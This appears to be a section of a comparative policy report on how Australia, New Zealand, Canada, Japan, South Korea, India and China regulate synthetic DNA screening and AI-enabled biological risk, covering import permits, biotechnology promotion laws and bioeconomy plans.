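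### Synthetic DNA and the next revisions

Neither government requires or proposes checks on orders for synthetic DNA in its AI strategy. The pathogen rules in both countries apply to people who hold or work with dangerous organisms, and a company that sells DNA may hold none. Both countries belong to the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. A Canadian company may therefore need a permit to send certain biological goods abroad, but export controls don't cover sales within Canada. On this evidence, neither country meets the measure on binding synthesis screening, although a separate rule or draft from a health or industry ministry would change that. Laboratories in both countries can buy from foreign suppliers that already screen under the industry's common protocol.

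Canada is better placed than Japan to act on AI-enabled biological risk, even though its AI strategy doesn't address it. The agency that understands the danger already licenses laboratories and can refuse a licence. If the planned amendments strengthened its powers over security, it could make answering the guideline's questions about AI, which are now only advisory, a condition of the licence. It would need permanent staff to judge the answers, and its evaluators found that it had too few. The licence would still not cover AI developers that don't handle pathogens.

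Japan could address AI-enabled biological risk through its AI policy. Ministers have promised to keep reviewing the AI law as models become more capable, and they expect to revise the plan again in 2027. Without a new law, they could give the health ministry a role in the item on CBRNE terrorism and make biological testing an explicit task for the AI Safety Institute.

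## Australia and New Zealand: biosecurity as border and farm protection

Canada and Japan guard against biological misuse mainly in the laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. Australia and New Zealand also regulate laboratories, but in both countries "biosecurity" usually means keeping foreign pests and diseases out. Australia allows laboratories to import synthetic DNA from suppliers that don't check orders. In May 2026 campaigners and scientists asked the agriculture minister to stop this by adding a condition to import permits.

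### Why the border comes first

Australia and New Zealand spent tens of millions of years cut off from other large landmasses. Their plants and animals evolved without many of the predators and diseases found elsewhere and often cannot cope with them. New Zealand's only native land mammals are bats, and the rats and stoats that people brought have helped to wipe out many of its birds. Australia has had similar trouble with rabbits, foxes and cane toads.

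Both countries also depend on farm exports, which other governments may refuse after an outbreak. An Australian agriculture official called foot-and-mouth disease the "big bad" of animal diseases and warned of an immediate effect on exports, according to Government Career's *Heads reflect on bio-threats*. Australia's Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry valued farm production at A$83.1 billion in 2021–22 and expected A$65.9 billion in exports the following year (Government Career, *DAFF sees future risks*). The department's *Biosecurity funding and expenditure report 2024‒25* cites an estimate that new pests and diseases would cause A$670 billion in damage over 50 years without the biosecurity system, and less than half of that with it.

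New Zealand's Biosecurity Act 1993 gives the government powers to exclude pests and unwanted organisms and to eradicate or manage those that get in. Australia's Biosecurity Act 2015 replaced a quarantine law from 1908. It commits the government to reducing the risk from pests and diseases to a very low level, though not to zero.

Both laws also cover human disease. In Australia the agriculture and health ministers administer the Act jointly, and the government used it to declare a human biosecurity emergency in March 2020 as COVID-19 spread. Biosecurity's association with farming therefore comes less from the wording of the law than from officials' daily work. In 2025 Australian officers inspected over 280,000 commercial consignments and confiscated almost 64 tonnes of meat products from travellers, AgroSpectrum Asia reported. Detector dogs found more than 40,000 high-risk items.

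### AI as an inspector's tool

Australia's federal, state and territory governments agreed on a National Biosecurity Strategy for 2022–2032, with six priorities that include a skilled workforce and sustainable funding. The sixth priority covers technology, research and data, and presents technology as a way to find pests and share information about them. New Zealand's equivalent, a 2016 statement called Biosecurity 2025, similarly treats technology as part of a "toolbox" for protecting farms and nature.

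Australia and New Zealand use AI in biosecurity to improve detection. The two countries have worked together on 3D X-ray scanners with software that learns to recognise fruit, meat and plants in luggage. In New Zealand, conservation groups have built thermal cameras that use AI to recognise stoats and possums. Genetic technology also tends to appear as an aid to inspectors. According to FST, Australian officials were exploring DNA fingerprinting to monitor imported dogs when David Littleproud was agriculture minister.

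State governments take a similar view of DNA synthesis. In NSW DPIRD's *DPIRD scientist unlocks the deep secrets of biology*, the chief scientist of New South Wales's primary industries department says a large synthesis project will strengthen protection against foot-and-mouth disease and invasive plant pathogens. The claim is reasonable because the same methods help researchers make vaccines and diagnostic tests. These uses also help explain why an agriculture official might think first of how synthetic DNA could help farms.

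The Australian government addresses the misuse of AI in its National AI Plan of December 2025. *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's safety chapter from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists efforts by the Department of Home Affairs and others to reduce the most serious risks from AI, including a "multiagency group on synthetic biology and AI". The chapter doesn't describe the danger or mention pathogens or weapons. Australia only narrowly meets the measure on official recognition, because the government placed synthetic biology among the serious security risks of AI without explaining why.

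### How synthetic DNA enters Australia

A researcher at a Melbourne university who orders a gene from a company abroad looks up the import rules in an online database called the Biosecurity Import Conditions system (BICON). Any importer can bring in some goods by following standing conditions, but other goods require a permit. Officials assess each permit application and write conditions into the permit, such as how the laboratory must store or use the material. When the parcel arrives, officers can check it against the paperwork.

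The department handled over 26,000 permit applications for all kinds of goods in 2024–25. The Biosecurity (Conditionally Non-prohibited Goods) Determination 2021 sets the standing conditions, and officials can amend it without a new Act. In 2025 they consulted on changes that would maintain protection against pests and diseases and simplify requirements where safe, according to the freight industry body FTA (2025).

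Other laws apply before and after the import, and some of them do address deliberate harm:

| Activity in Australia | Main law | What it controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Importing synthetic DNA | Biosecurity Act 2015 | Entry of goods that could bring in pests or diseases |
| Modifying an organism | Gene Technology Act 2000 | The work, the organisation and the containment facility |
| Holding anthrax, Ebola virus or another listed agent | National Health Security Act 2007 | Registration of the laboratory and security of the agent |
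| Making a biological weapon | Crimes (Biological Weapons) Act 1976 | A crime under federal law |

A synthetic fragment can escape these controls. There may be no genetic modification to license until someone puts the fragment into an organism, and the laboratory need not register it unless it is itself a listed agent. A government official is likely to have a reason to look at the order only when the fragment is imported, and the current permit rules don't require the supplier to have screened the order.

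### The request to the agriculture minister

In *AI, bioterrorism and the urgent need for Australian action* (2024), Greg Sadler, who runs the Australian non-profit Good Ancestors, wrote that experts feared that within a few years AI would give tens of thousands of people the ability to create a pathogen. He argued for stricter rules on imported synthetic DNA.

Campaigners then tried to get the idea into the National AI Plan. Emails released by the industry department (DISR, 2026) under freedom of information law show that they met with the office of Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, in November 2025. The campaigners suggested that the government announce compulsory screening of all imported synthetic DNA, which they called "very achievable and free". In reply, an adviser reported having followed up with the department. The plan, published less than two weeks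 later, included the sentence about the multiagency group but no import rule.

On 4 May 2026 more than 125 people wrote to the agriculture minister, Julie Collins. They included biosecurity researchers, AI specialists, the independent MP Kate Chaney and members of the public. They made three requests:

- Every import permit for synthetic DNA or RNA should require a supplier that checks orders for dangerous sequences and, when it finds one, verifies the customer.
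- Officials should give priority to background checks on applicants for higher-risk material, using a "fit and proper person" test that already exists in law.
- The department should review the whole system, including DNA made in Australia and benchtop synthesisers, with the new AI Safety Institute and others.

The signatories reasoned that AI could now supply expertise that attackers used to lack, so physical materials were the best place to intervene. Australians order custom DNA from abroad, and the largest suppliers already screen orders voluntarily. A permit condition would therefore change little for most laboratories, but would make it illegal to buy from the few suppliers that don't screen. Sadler added in EIN Presswire's *Experts call on Agriculture Minister to close AI-enabled biosecurity gap* (2026) that the government should publicise the requirement, because screening deters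 only people who know about it.

The letter makes a stronger case about materials than about expertise. The signatories wrote that the knowledge barrier "has changed", citing tests in which AI models outperformed specialists. But outperforming specialists on a test is different from helping a novice do laboratory work, and the largest public trial of the latter, described earlier, was inconclusive. One signatory, Brendan Walker-Munro of Southern Cross University, has since told the broadcaster ABC that having the instructions is different from having the practical ability, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发*.

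The proposal still makes sense despite that qualification, because a trained biologist needs DNA as much as a beginner does. Lianhe Zaobao also reported that Anthropic had disclosed five cases of prohibited use that could have supported biological weapons work, all by researchers outside the United States. If misuse comes mainly from trained people, checking materials becomes more useful, because they are the ones who could use what they order.

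### Could officials do it without a new law?

The campaigners argue that officials could decide unscreened DNA poses an unacceptable risk and start refusing to admit it immediately. The Act lets the Director of Biosecurity, who heads the agriculture department, attach conditions to permits, and it commits Australia to keeping biosecurity risk very low.

The first step is sound, but the second is open to challenge. The Act defines a biosecurity risk by how likely a disease or pest is to enter Australia, establish itself or spread, and how much harm it could do. Synthetic DNA is neither a disease nor a pest, and the harm the campaigners fear depends on what somebody later does with it. An importer who lost a permit could argue that the department had used a quarantine power to police crime. The department could answer that it routinely restricts goods for what they might introduce, and that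 protecting human health is one of the Act's purposes, though a cautious official might want legal advice before relying on that answer.

A smaller problem is that the permit condition the campaigners asked for would not cover goods that can enter without a permit under standing conditions. To cover any fragments that enter this way, officials would also have to amend the Determination, which they could do without a new Act of Parliament.

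If the legal doubt proved serious, an amendment might not take long. On 1 July 2026, the government introduced a bill amending the same Act to make border work more efficient. OPAX's *Biosecurity Amendment (Improving Operational Efficiency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists it as passed by 15 September.

The claim that screening would place no extra burden on the regulator is harder to accept, because the same letter asks officials to verify that suppliers comply and to run more background checks. Someone would have to decide which foreign companies screen properly. Once the certification scheme under the American policy of November 2026 is running, Australia could accept certification as proof and check only uncertified suppliers itself.

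### What the released papers reveal about officials

Australia's Department of Home Affairs has released heavily redacted notes of officials' meetings on synthetic biology and AI. In one meeting, the officials endorsed "Protect and Promote", their name for regulation that addresses risk without burdening an industry that earns the country significant revenue. They concluded that current rules offered some protection "for now" but might need adjusting later.

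According to notes dated 30 January 2026, the agriculture department described established synthetic DNA companies as highly compliant in screening their own orders, but said that falling costs had brought new companies into the market. The next words are redacted. Officials also discussed whether keeping a gene catalogue in Australia could reduce the risk from rising imports of genetic material. Members warned that companies might avoid talking to the government if they expected regulation to follow, although companies did want general information about the risks.

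The agriculture department also told colleagues that the United States and the EU were favouring education over heavier regulation. But the European Commission proposed compulsory customer checks in December 2025, and the White House tied federal research money to certified suppliers the following November. Home Affairs gave the meeting a better indication of what was coming when it noted that the American administration was encouraging friendly countries to consider screening, with different levels of compulsion.

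Some of these discussions probably took place in the group that the National AI Plan mentions, which Sadler calls SYNAPSE, the Synthetic Biology and AI Protection Security Effort. In May 2026 he said that the agriculture and home affairs departments had co-chaired it for over a year, and that its members included the police, the defence department and the national science agency. SYNAPSE counts only partly towards the measure on dedicated institutions, as does the American monitoring group. Its stated subject fits the measure, but it coordinates officials from other bodies and has no known powers of its own.

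According to the papers, agriculture officials knew about synthetic DNA, understood how suppliers screened it and had noticed the weak point in the market, but preferred to wait. That preference explains the lack of a rule better than confusion about the word "biosecurity" would.

### The government's position

The government has responded publicly with general AI policy. In the National AI Plan it decided against a separate AI law and made each regulator responsible for AI harms in its own field. It kept to this approach in July 2026, promising that every relevant agency would pursue AI safety under existing laws, with new powers and tougher enforcement where necessary. In *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), Kate Chaney, the MP who had signed the letter, called this too slow and "a really hands-off approach" for a technology with such wide effects.

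The government's general policy neither accepts nor rejects the permit condition. It arguably supports the campaigners, who quoted it to the minister. If regulators must deal with AI harms in their own fields, and DNA imports fall within the agriculture department's field, the department should act. The policy is weak because a regulator can just as easily decide that bioterrorism is another agency's responsibility. In September 2025 The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* argued that nobody in Australia was responsible for the risks of general-purpose AI.

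Existing privacy, consumer and workplace laws wouldn't help much because they provide no way to check a DNA sequence or control an open model running offline, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *From Algorithm to Biology*. The paper recommends controls at the points where a digital design becomes physical, such as DNA suppliers and benchtop DNA synthesisers.

Australia doesn't meet the measures on binding synthesis screening or legal duties on AI developers. Before the plan, it was considering compulsory "guardrails" for high-risk and general-purpose AI. The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* (2025) had urged the government to complete that process, partly because of biological and chemical weapons.

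### New Zealand's gene technology bill

New Zealand's plans for synthesis screening are part of a much larger debate about genetic modification. The Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996 requires approval for every genetically modified organism, and the country grows no modified crops commercially. In December 2024 the government introduced the Gene Technology Bill to replace this system with a dedicated regulator and risk-based rules, under which low-risk work would need much less approval or none.

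The Australian campaigners cited the 2025 version of the bill as New Zealand's step towards screening requirements. In August 2025, The Strategist described New Zealand as still considering extra regulation of DNA synthesis. A year later, Hopkins treated New Zealand's plans as parallel to those of Britain, which then had voluntary guidance, and the EU, which had a draft law. None of the three accounts describes a legal requirement in force.

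New Zealand doesn't meet the measure on binding synthesis screening unless Parliament enacted a screening duty before its three-year term ended, which was due to happen in late 2026. Unfinished bills lapse at a general election unless the next Parliament revives them. Even an enacted duty might need detailed regulations before suppliers had specific rules to follow.

Public opposition to the reforms has focused on farms and the environment. GE-Free NZ, a campaign group, has petitioned against a separate bill amending the 1996 Act. It argues that the bill would let officials approve outdoor releases without notifying the public, threatening the premium New Zealand exporters gain from being free of genetic modification. The group also objects to the open release of organisms made with AI, but it is worried about what officials might permit, not about weapons. These objections give ministers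 a reason to reassure farmers but no particular reason to consider who is buying DNA.

New Zealand would also find it harder than Australia to require screening of synthetic genetic material without a new law. Officials there control risky imports through import health standards, which set the conditions for each type of goods. But the Biosecurity Act 1993 is about organisms. It counts a genetic structure as an organism only if it can replicate itself, and most short synthetic fragments cannot. A screening rule is therefore more likely to need the gene technology legislation or another new law. New Zealand does prohibit biological weapons themselves, under the 1987 disarmament law that also made the country nuclear-free.

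### Does farm protection crowd out concern about misuse?

The argument that farm protection crowds out work on deliberate misuse rests mainly on attention and money. The Australian department justifies its budget by the losses it prevents on farms, and its published results count meat, insects and grapes. Officials who assess an import application ask whether the import could bring in a pest or disease, and nothing in that routine prompts them to look for a person deliberately ordering harmless-looking genetic fragments. In New Zealand, the export trade has dominated the debate over the reform that was supposed to include screening.

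But Australia has long had separate policies on deliberate misuse. After Iraq used chemical weapons in 1984, the government convened the first meetings of the Australia Group, an export control forum whose members have since discussed the dual-use risks of AI. Australia's rules on listed pathogens date from 2007. The foreign affairs, health and home affairs departments handle this work, mostly under other names such as "counter-proliferation" or "health security", so a search for "biosecurity" in Australian policy misses much of it. Like Australia, Canada and Japan lack a screening rule, though border protection for farms dominates their policies less.

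The opposing claim, that a strong border system already gives a government the means to act, has more support in Australia than anywhere else covered so far. Importers already apply for permits, the department sets conditions on them, and false paperwork can lead to large fines. In 2025 a grape exporter was fined more than A$1 million for misleading documents about a shipment to New Zealand. The American government had to create its rule through research grants, which leaves out private buyers, whereas a permit condition would cover companies and universities alike.

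The permit condition depends on paperwork, though, because inspectors can do little with the DNA itself. Atanda (2026), in *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, found that American border officers can seize suspect biological material but lack standard protocols for identifying it. Australian officers would have the same difficulty with an undeclared tube in the post, and a detector dog trained on fruit and meat would probably ignore it. The condition would affect people who apply for permits and suppliers who want their business. A determined buyer could still find a careless supplier and leave the contents off the label, though doing so might be an offence.

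Enforcement would also fall to Australia's agriculture department. The national auditor, ANAO, has noted that recent reviews found weaknesses in the department's workforce planning and in its response to people who break biosecurity rules. The department struggles to follow up on routine violations such as banned fruit, and it would need extra specialists to examine a foreign company's screening software.

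Farm protection could still be the campaigners' best argument inside the department. David Kainer, a computational biologist at the University of Queensland, warned in the ABC report that people could misuse the same AI techniques to design pathogens that attack crops. A threat to wheat or cattle falls within the agriculture minister's ordinary responsibilities, so she could act on it without taking on a counter-terrorism role. The campaigners' letter mentions crops only as something synthetic DNA can improve.

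## South Korea, India and China: promoting the bioeconomy and guarding against misuse

In South Korea, India and China, much of the policy on engineered biology comes from officials who want the industry to grow. All three governments expect AI and automation to speed up the design of useful organisms, and each has a plan to build that capacity. South Korea's plan is a law that allows the government to use certain safety powers but doesn't require it to. India's 2024 policy covers biosecurity in part of one sentence. China's 2022 bioeconomy plan makes biosecurity a priority, but focuses mostly on epidemics, pests and laboratory accidents.

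### South Korea's law on synthetic biology

South Korea's National Assembly passed the Synthetic Biology Promotion Act on 2 April 2025, and it took effect on 23 April 2026. The government describes it as the first law of its kind in the world. Ministers had named synthetic biology a national strategic technology in December 2023, and Choi Soo-jin, a member of the assembly, introduced the bill in September 2024. The law firm Hwawoo's *세계최초로 제정된 합성생물학육성법* (2025) expects the law to give companies a stable environment for investment and South Korea early influence over international standards.

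The Act gives the government a few duties and many powers. 법무법인 세종's *합성생물학 육성법 공포(2025. 4. 22.) 안내* (2025), a summary by the firm known in English as Shin & Kim, goes through the main articles:

| Subject | What the Act provides |
| --- | --- |
| Five-year plan (Article 5) | The science minister must write one |
| Consultation (Article 27) | Ministries must hear experts and interested parties when they make plans |
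| Research hubs (Article 15) | The minister may designate them |
| Public biofoundries (Article 19) | The government may build and run them |
| Research data (Article 21) | The government may adopt policies on its use |
| Research guidelines (Article 25) | The minister may issue them |
| Safety management system (Article 26) | The minister may set one up after consulting other ministries |

A biofoundry is an automated laboratory that repeats a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning. For example, a small company that wants a yeast to make a cosmetics ingredient could apply to a public biofoundry. Machines there would assemble the DNA, put it into cells and measure how much of the ingredient each version produced. Software could then use the results to propose better designs.

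The rules for these laboratories cover applications and fees, according to Digital Today. They also specify which kinds of research data users and the operator can agree to share, and how they register and store it. In a national emergency, the government can prioritize urgent projects or waive fees.

### What the Korean safety provisions require

Articles 25 and 26 of the Act come closest to addressing misuse. Article 25 lets the science minister issue guidelines to prevent the uncertainties of synthetic biology and create an "autonomous and safe" research environment, which suggests that laboratories would largely supervise themselves. The Asia Business Daily's *Synthetic Biology Promotion Act Enforced* reports that the ministry expects the guidelines to cover biological risks, environmental effects and ethics, and plans to monitor research institutions. Biological risks could include deliberate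 misuse, but the ministry did not mention it.

The enforcement decree fills in the details that the Act leaves open. The ministry published a draft in February 2026 and took comments until 6 April. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Launch of Synthetic Biology as a National Strategy*, the draft lists the main items that the research guidelines must contain and describes how the ministry will manage safety and monitor research. Much of the rest concerns the government's own work, such as how plans are written, who sits on committees and how hubs and biofoundries are designated.

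The decree therefore puts most of its obligations on officials. Researchers take on duties mainly by using a public biofoundry, which has application rules and a data agreement. A private laboratory that never uses one would have to turn to the guidelines instead. Neither law firm mentions a penalty for ignoring the guidelines, or any duty to check orders for synthetic DNA or assess a biological design tool before publishing it.

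Of the articles Shin & Kim describe in South Korea's bioengineering law, ten deal with plans, institutions, research programmes, data, standards, training and international cooperation, and only two with safety. The Korea Times' *Korea enacts sweeping law to fast-track bioengineering* reported officials' view that safety provisions run throughout the law, which is generous given that count.

The ministry promised to finish the guidelines and the first five-year plan in 2026, and these will largely determine what the safety articles mean in practice. Work on the plan began in February, with five groups covering technology, industry, talent and infrastructure, regulation, and international cooperation. Safety has no group of its own, but at the first meeting Oh Daehyun, the official in charge of strategic technology policy, said the government had to encourage innovation and thoroughly establish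 safety management, according to The Asia Business Daily's *First Step Toward National Strategy for Synthetic Biology* (2026).

Other Korean laws do address misuse. The infectious disease law controls who may hold the most dangerous pathogens, and a separate law prohibits biological weapons and regulates trade in the agents that people could use to make them. Like their Canadian and Japanese counterparts, these laws do little about designs that exist only on a computer.

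South Korea has been more explicit about biosecurity in its international work. In September 2025 it hosted a workshop to draft a recommendation on responsible synthetic biology for the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The draft was to cover both biosafety and biosecurity, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea to Lead Global Discussions on Synthetic Biology Norms* (2025). OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but members are expected to follow them, so the ministry could write domestic guidelines to match a text it helped draft.

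### Where the Korean money goes

In October 2026 Prime Minister Han Seong-sook said the South Korean government would choose 200 "frontier" biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies by 2030, 50 a year, and give each a dedicated director for up to five years. The Korea Times' *PM says to foster 200 'frontier' bio, pharmaceutical firms by 2030* (2026) put the financing at 150 billion won (about $112 million) over three years, with 60 billion in investment and 90 billion in loan guarantees.

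The industry and science ministries also want to build a larger project, a manufacturing centre where companies can try out microbes developed with AI in public biofoundries. An industry ministry official expected it to cost about 300 billion won over five years from 2028 if it passes a review in 2027, according to Seoul Shinmun. In August 2026 President Lee Jae Myung included biotechnology among seven projects meant to drive the economy after semiconductors. The Standard's *South Korea unveils future technology drivers, targets moon landing by 2030* (2026) lists AI infrastructure for biology by 2030 and autonomous laboratories among the goals.

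The other main investment is in data. The Electronic Times' *과기정통부, 바이오데이터 연구 활용 기반 조성 박차* (2026) reported that the science ministry and a state research institute have begun preparatory work on a law to promote the use of biological data and AI in research. The law would carry out the AI Bio National Strategy that ministers adopted in December 2025. It would be a natural place to decide which data should have restricted access, because developers train biological design tools on biological data, but its announced purpose is to make data easier to use.

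None of these announcements sets aside money for preventing misuse. South Korea does not meet the measure on binding synthesis screening, and its biotechnology policy does not meet the measure on dedicated money or institutions. The AI Basic Act, South Korea's general law on AI, is separate from its biotechnology policy.

### India's BioE3 policy

India's cabinet approved the BioE3 (biotechnology for economy, environment and employment) policy in August 2024. The policy supports six areas: chemicals and enzymes, new foods, advanced medicines, farming that can withstand climate change, carbon capture, and research at sea and in space. It aims to grow the bioeconomy from $151 billion in 2023 to $300 billion by 2030, according to *Filling Policy and Implementation Gaps to Build India as a Biomanufacturing Hub* (Ajaykumar and Ramakrishnan, 2025).

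The Department of Biotechnology's *BioE3 Policy* relies on two kinds of shared centre. Biomanufacturing hubs give researchers and small companies equipment for trial production, which many of them cannot afford. Bio-AI hubs bring biologists and computer scientists together to work on data about genes, proteins and medical images. The policy describes using such data to find principles for designing molecules, which would guide the engineering of microbes. The electronics ministry is to help set up the hubs so that scientists can design, test and modify microorganisms quickly. India thus plans to fund the development of biological design tools.

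Biosecurity appears in the section on regulation, where the department promises better coordination between ministries and "seamless integration of biosafety and biosecurity considerations". The clause does not define either term, name an official responsible for this or provide a budget. The same section calls for regulators to work faster without becoming less strict, so that products reach the market sooner.

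The policy's data rules also favour openness. They require discoveries and inventions to be freely available to other scientists, subject to intellectual property rights and the terms on which researchers obtained the data. This should help small Indian laboratories that cannot afford commercial tools. But the department lists no exception for results or models that someone could misuse, so the policy gives a hub no guidance on whether to publish them.

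NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, proposed going much further in its July 2026 *Roadmap for Building India as a Leading BioEconomy Powerhouse by 2035*. The roadmap values the country's bioeconomy at $195.3 billion in 2025 and aims for $691 billion by 2035. It recommends a growth fund of 500 billion rupees over ten years, mainly to help companies get from a working prototype to a factory. It also recommends regulatory sandboxes for AI-designed drugs and other products, in which regulators let companies try new products under relaxed or special rules.

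One of the roadmap's six proposed national missions, the One Health Grid, concerns biosecurity. It would use AI to detect disease in people, animals and the environment, and would coordinate the response. The health ministry and the Indian Council of Medical Research would lead it. The grid could detect an engineered outbreak as well as a natural one, but as a surveillance system it would act only after an outbreak had started.

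### India's older laws and the ricin arrests

India regulates engineered organisms mainly through rules the government issued in 1989 under its environmental protection law, which also cover hazardous microorganisms. A university that wants to modify a bacterium needs its own biosafety committee. A national committee in the Department of Biotechnology reviews riskier experiments, and another under the environment ministry decides on large-scale use and release. The rules apply to private companies as well as public institutions, so they reach further than American grant conditions. They are meant to keep organisms from harming people or the environment, and reviewers have little reason to ask whether someone might turn the results into a weapon.

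India's Weapons of Mass Destruction Act of 2005 prohibits making, acquiring or possessing biological weapons and passing them to terrorists, with prison terms from five years to life. In 2022 Parliament added a ban on financing such weapons. Someone who knowingly used a chatbot to build a biological weapon would be as guilty under this law as someone who used a textbook. But the law mainly punishes people who are already trying to cause harm, and doesn't require DNA suppliers to check their customers or AI developers to test their models.

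In November 2025, Gujarat's anti-terrorism squad arrested three men, one of them a doctor, and accused them of planning an attack. Investigators suspected the doctor of trying to prepare ricin, the plant toxin in the Cologne case of 2018. Synthesis screening would not have helped, because ricin comes from a plant and can be obtained without ordering DNA. The 1989 rules, which centre on microorganisms and engineered organisms, would probably not have helped either.

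The arrests are still relevant to AI because they show that people with some scientific training may attempt this sort of attack, and that India relies on police intelligence to find them. If such a person questioned a model running on its developer's servers, the developer would have a record of the exchange, but Indian law does not specifically require developers to look for biological misuse or report it.

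### Calls for one Indian biosecurity framework

India divides responsibility for biology among several agencies. A gene therapy company, for example, needs separate approvals from the biotechnology department, the drug regulator and the medical research council, according to Ajaykumar and Ramakrishnan. A bill introduced in 2013 would have created a single biotechnology regulator, but Parliament never passed it, partly because of objections about transparency, state powers and the environment. The regulator would mostly have judged product safety, and creating it would not by itself have made anyone responsible for preventing misuse.

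Indian scientists have asked for broader measures. An article by IndiaBioscience, a science outreach organisation, notes that India has no national biosecurity strategy. It proposes a national task force, expert checks on AI tools, tighter rules on making and importing synthetic DNA, and a requirement that researchers assess their own projects for misuse when they apply for grants. The grant requirement might be the easiest to adopt, because the government is about to pay for the Bio-AI hubs and can set the terms.

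*Navigating AI Bio-risk Frontier* (Sarawagi and Namdeo, 2026), by two researchers at the Indian Institute of Science, examines whether three existing policies could help address AI-enabled biological risk, including India's 2023 data protection law and the medical research council's guidelines on AI. The law covers health and genetic information about individuals, but not biological design tools or automated laboratories. The guidelines keep humans in charge of clinical decisions and have little to offer outside health care.

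India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 set out the government's general approach to AI, which relies mostly on existing laws. The government describes AI as a dual-use technology that matters for national security, and wants developers to build safeguards into high-risk models. It also assigns work to an AI Safety Institute, a governance group of officials and a committee of technical experts. Sarawagi and Namdeo see the guidelines as an opening to address biological risk and suggest adding biosecurity specialists to the committee, but they cite no passage that deals with pathogens or biological weapons.

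Their other recommendations include encouraging DNA suppliers to adopt international screening standards and giving India the ability to evaluate AI models for biological threats. India does not yet do either in any binding or regular way. They argue that the delay occurs because, in most countries, policymakers with limited resources see the combination of AI and biology as a future problem and deal with more urgent ones first. That fits India, where the same officials must handle tuberculosis, drug resistance and food safety.

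### China's bioeconomy and five-year plans

China's planners gave biosecurity more space than the governments of South Korea and India did. In May 2022 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, issued a bioeconomy plan through 2025. It named four priority fields: medicine, agriculture, replacing fossil-based products with biomass-based ones, and biosecurity. It encouraged drug developers to use AI and large datasets, and called for biotechnology and information technology to be developed together.

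The biosecurity part concerns epidemics, animal and plant disease, invasive species, laboratory safety and the protection of China's genetic resources. These are largely the subjects of the Biosecurity Law, which took effect a year earlier. The planners also saw biosecurity as an industry, since companies can make money supplying the vaccines, tests and protective equipment the country needs. They did not treat AI as a source of biological danger, and few governments had done so when the plan came out, about six months before ChatGPT.

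In October 2025, the leadership of China's Communist Party adopted recommendations for the current five-year plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The recommendations call for biomanufacturing to become a new source of growth, alongside quantum technology, nuclear fusion and AI-powered robots, and for industries across the economy to adopt AI. The national security section lists AI and biology among the newer fields in which China should build up its defences, together with data, space, the deep sea and others.

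The list places AI and biosecurity almost side by side but doesn't connect them. A ministry could read it as an instruction to study AI-enabled biological risk, or continue to treat the two separately, as the law and most regulators do. The Party's recommendations give biosecurity in general more political weight, but China's official recognition of its connection with AI still comes mainly from the voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework.

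China's plans also influence India and South Korea. NITI Aayog cites China's use of successive five-year plans to build industry at scale as a reason for India to hurry, and Ajaykumar and Ramakrishnan warn that India will fall behind without faster reform. Hwawoo similarly notes, in discussing South Korea, that the United States, China and the EU have all increased investment in synthetic biology. This competition makes a safety rule that slows domestic companies harder to defend unless competitors also follow it.

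### Comparing the text and the money

Any comparison of the three plans is rough because one is a statute, another is a policy paper, and the Chinese documents direct the work of ministries.

| | South Korea | India | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth goal | 200 "frontier" companies by 2030 | $300 billion bioeconomy by 2030 | Biomanufacturing as a new source of growth |
| Money for growth | 150 billion won in financing; about 300 billion won more under review | 500 billion rupees proposed by NITI Aayog | Spread across ministries, provinces and state funds |
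| Space given to safety | Two articles, both optional | Part of one sentence in BioE3 | One of four priority fields in the 2022 plan |
| Main dangers considered | Biological, environmental and ethical risks of research | Not specified | Epidemics, pests, laboratory accidents, loss of genetic resources |
| AI as a source of biological danger | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |

How much a government writes about biosecurity is a poor guide to what it will do. China writes the most of the three but has no screening rule for synthetic DNA. Indian officials could base a strict grant condition on a single sentence in one policy. Funding is a better guide, because governments have to pay people to review projects and inspect laboratories. The funding that South Korea has announced and India's NITI Aayog has proposed is for companies, factories and research, and none is specifically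 for preventing misuse.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, which South Korea hosted with Britain, ministers from 27 countries, including South Korea and India, identified help with chemical or biological weapons as a possible severe risk of advanced AI. Neither government addressed this risk in the biotechnology policies described here, although India approved BioE3 within three months of the summit and South Korea passed its Act almost a year after it. A joint international statement assigns no tasks to national ministries, so it counts only partly as official recognition.

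### Does growth build defence?

Supporters of these plans can argue that a strong biotechnology industry better protects a country against any outbreak, including an engineered one. India's experience supports this argument. Its companies and public research institutions had been building up vaccine production for decades before COVID-19, and a government cannot create that capacity after an outbreak begins. India administered more than 2.2 billion doses between 2020 and 2022, and had sent 162.9 million doses to 96 countries by February 2022, according to Ajaykumar and Ramakrishnan.

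The Korean law connects growth and defence more deliberately. A biofoundry that works mostly on industrial enzymes could switch to tests or vaccine candidates during an epidemic, with the government setting priorities and waiving fees. Shin & Kim partly credit synthetic biology for how quickly Pfizer and Moderna developed their COVID-19 vaccines. AI could shorten the work further. Sarawagi and Namdeo describe a project by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, that aims to cut vaccine design and development from several years to a few months, with security safeguards built in.

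A domestic industry also gives a government companies it can regulate and people who understand the technology. An Indian ministry can inspect a DNA supplier in Hyderabad more easily than one in another country. A regulator will also find it easier to hire someone who can judge a risky experiment if the country's universities train such people.

One objection is that these benefits mostly arrive after something has gone wrong, while the plans make the tools more widely available immediately. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, calls the civilian benefits substantial and the security risk equally severe, since both come from the same tools. Sarawagi and Namdeo warn of misuse by experts and of growing numbers of people doing advanced biological design with poor supervision. They argue that voluntary norms are not enough when design capabilities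 grow faster than the institutions overseeing them. India's hubs are meant to bring in the start-ups and smaller laboratories that have the least experience of biosecurity.

Defences do not always keep up with biological threats. Even if a vaccine arrives within a few months, people fall ill in the meantime, and factories cannot make a vaccine or drug until scientists have identified the pathogen and found something that works against it. Preventing an attack could save more lives than responding to it quickly, though no one can say how likely such an attack is.

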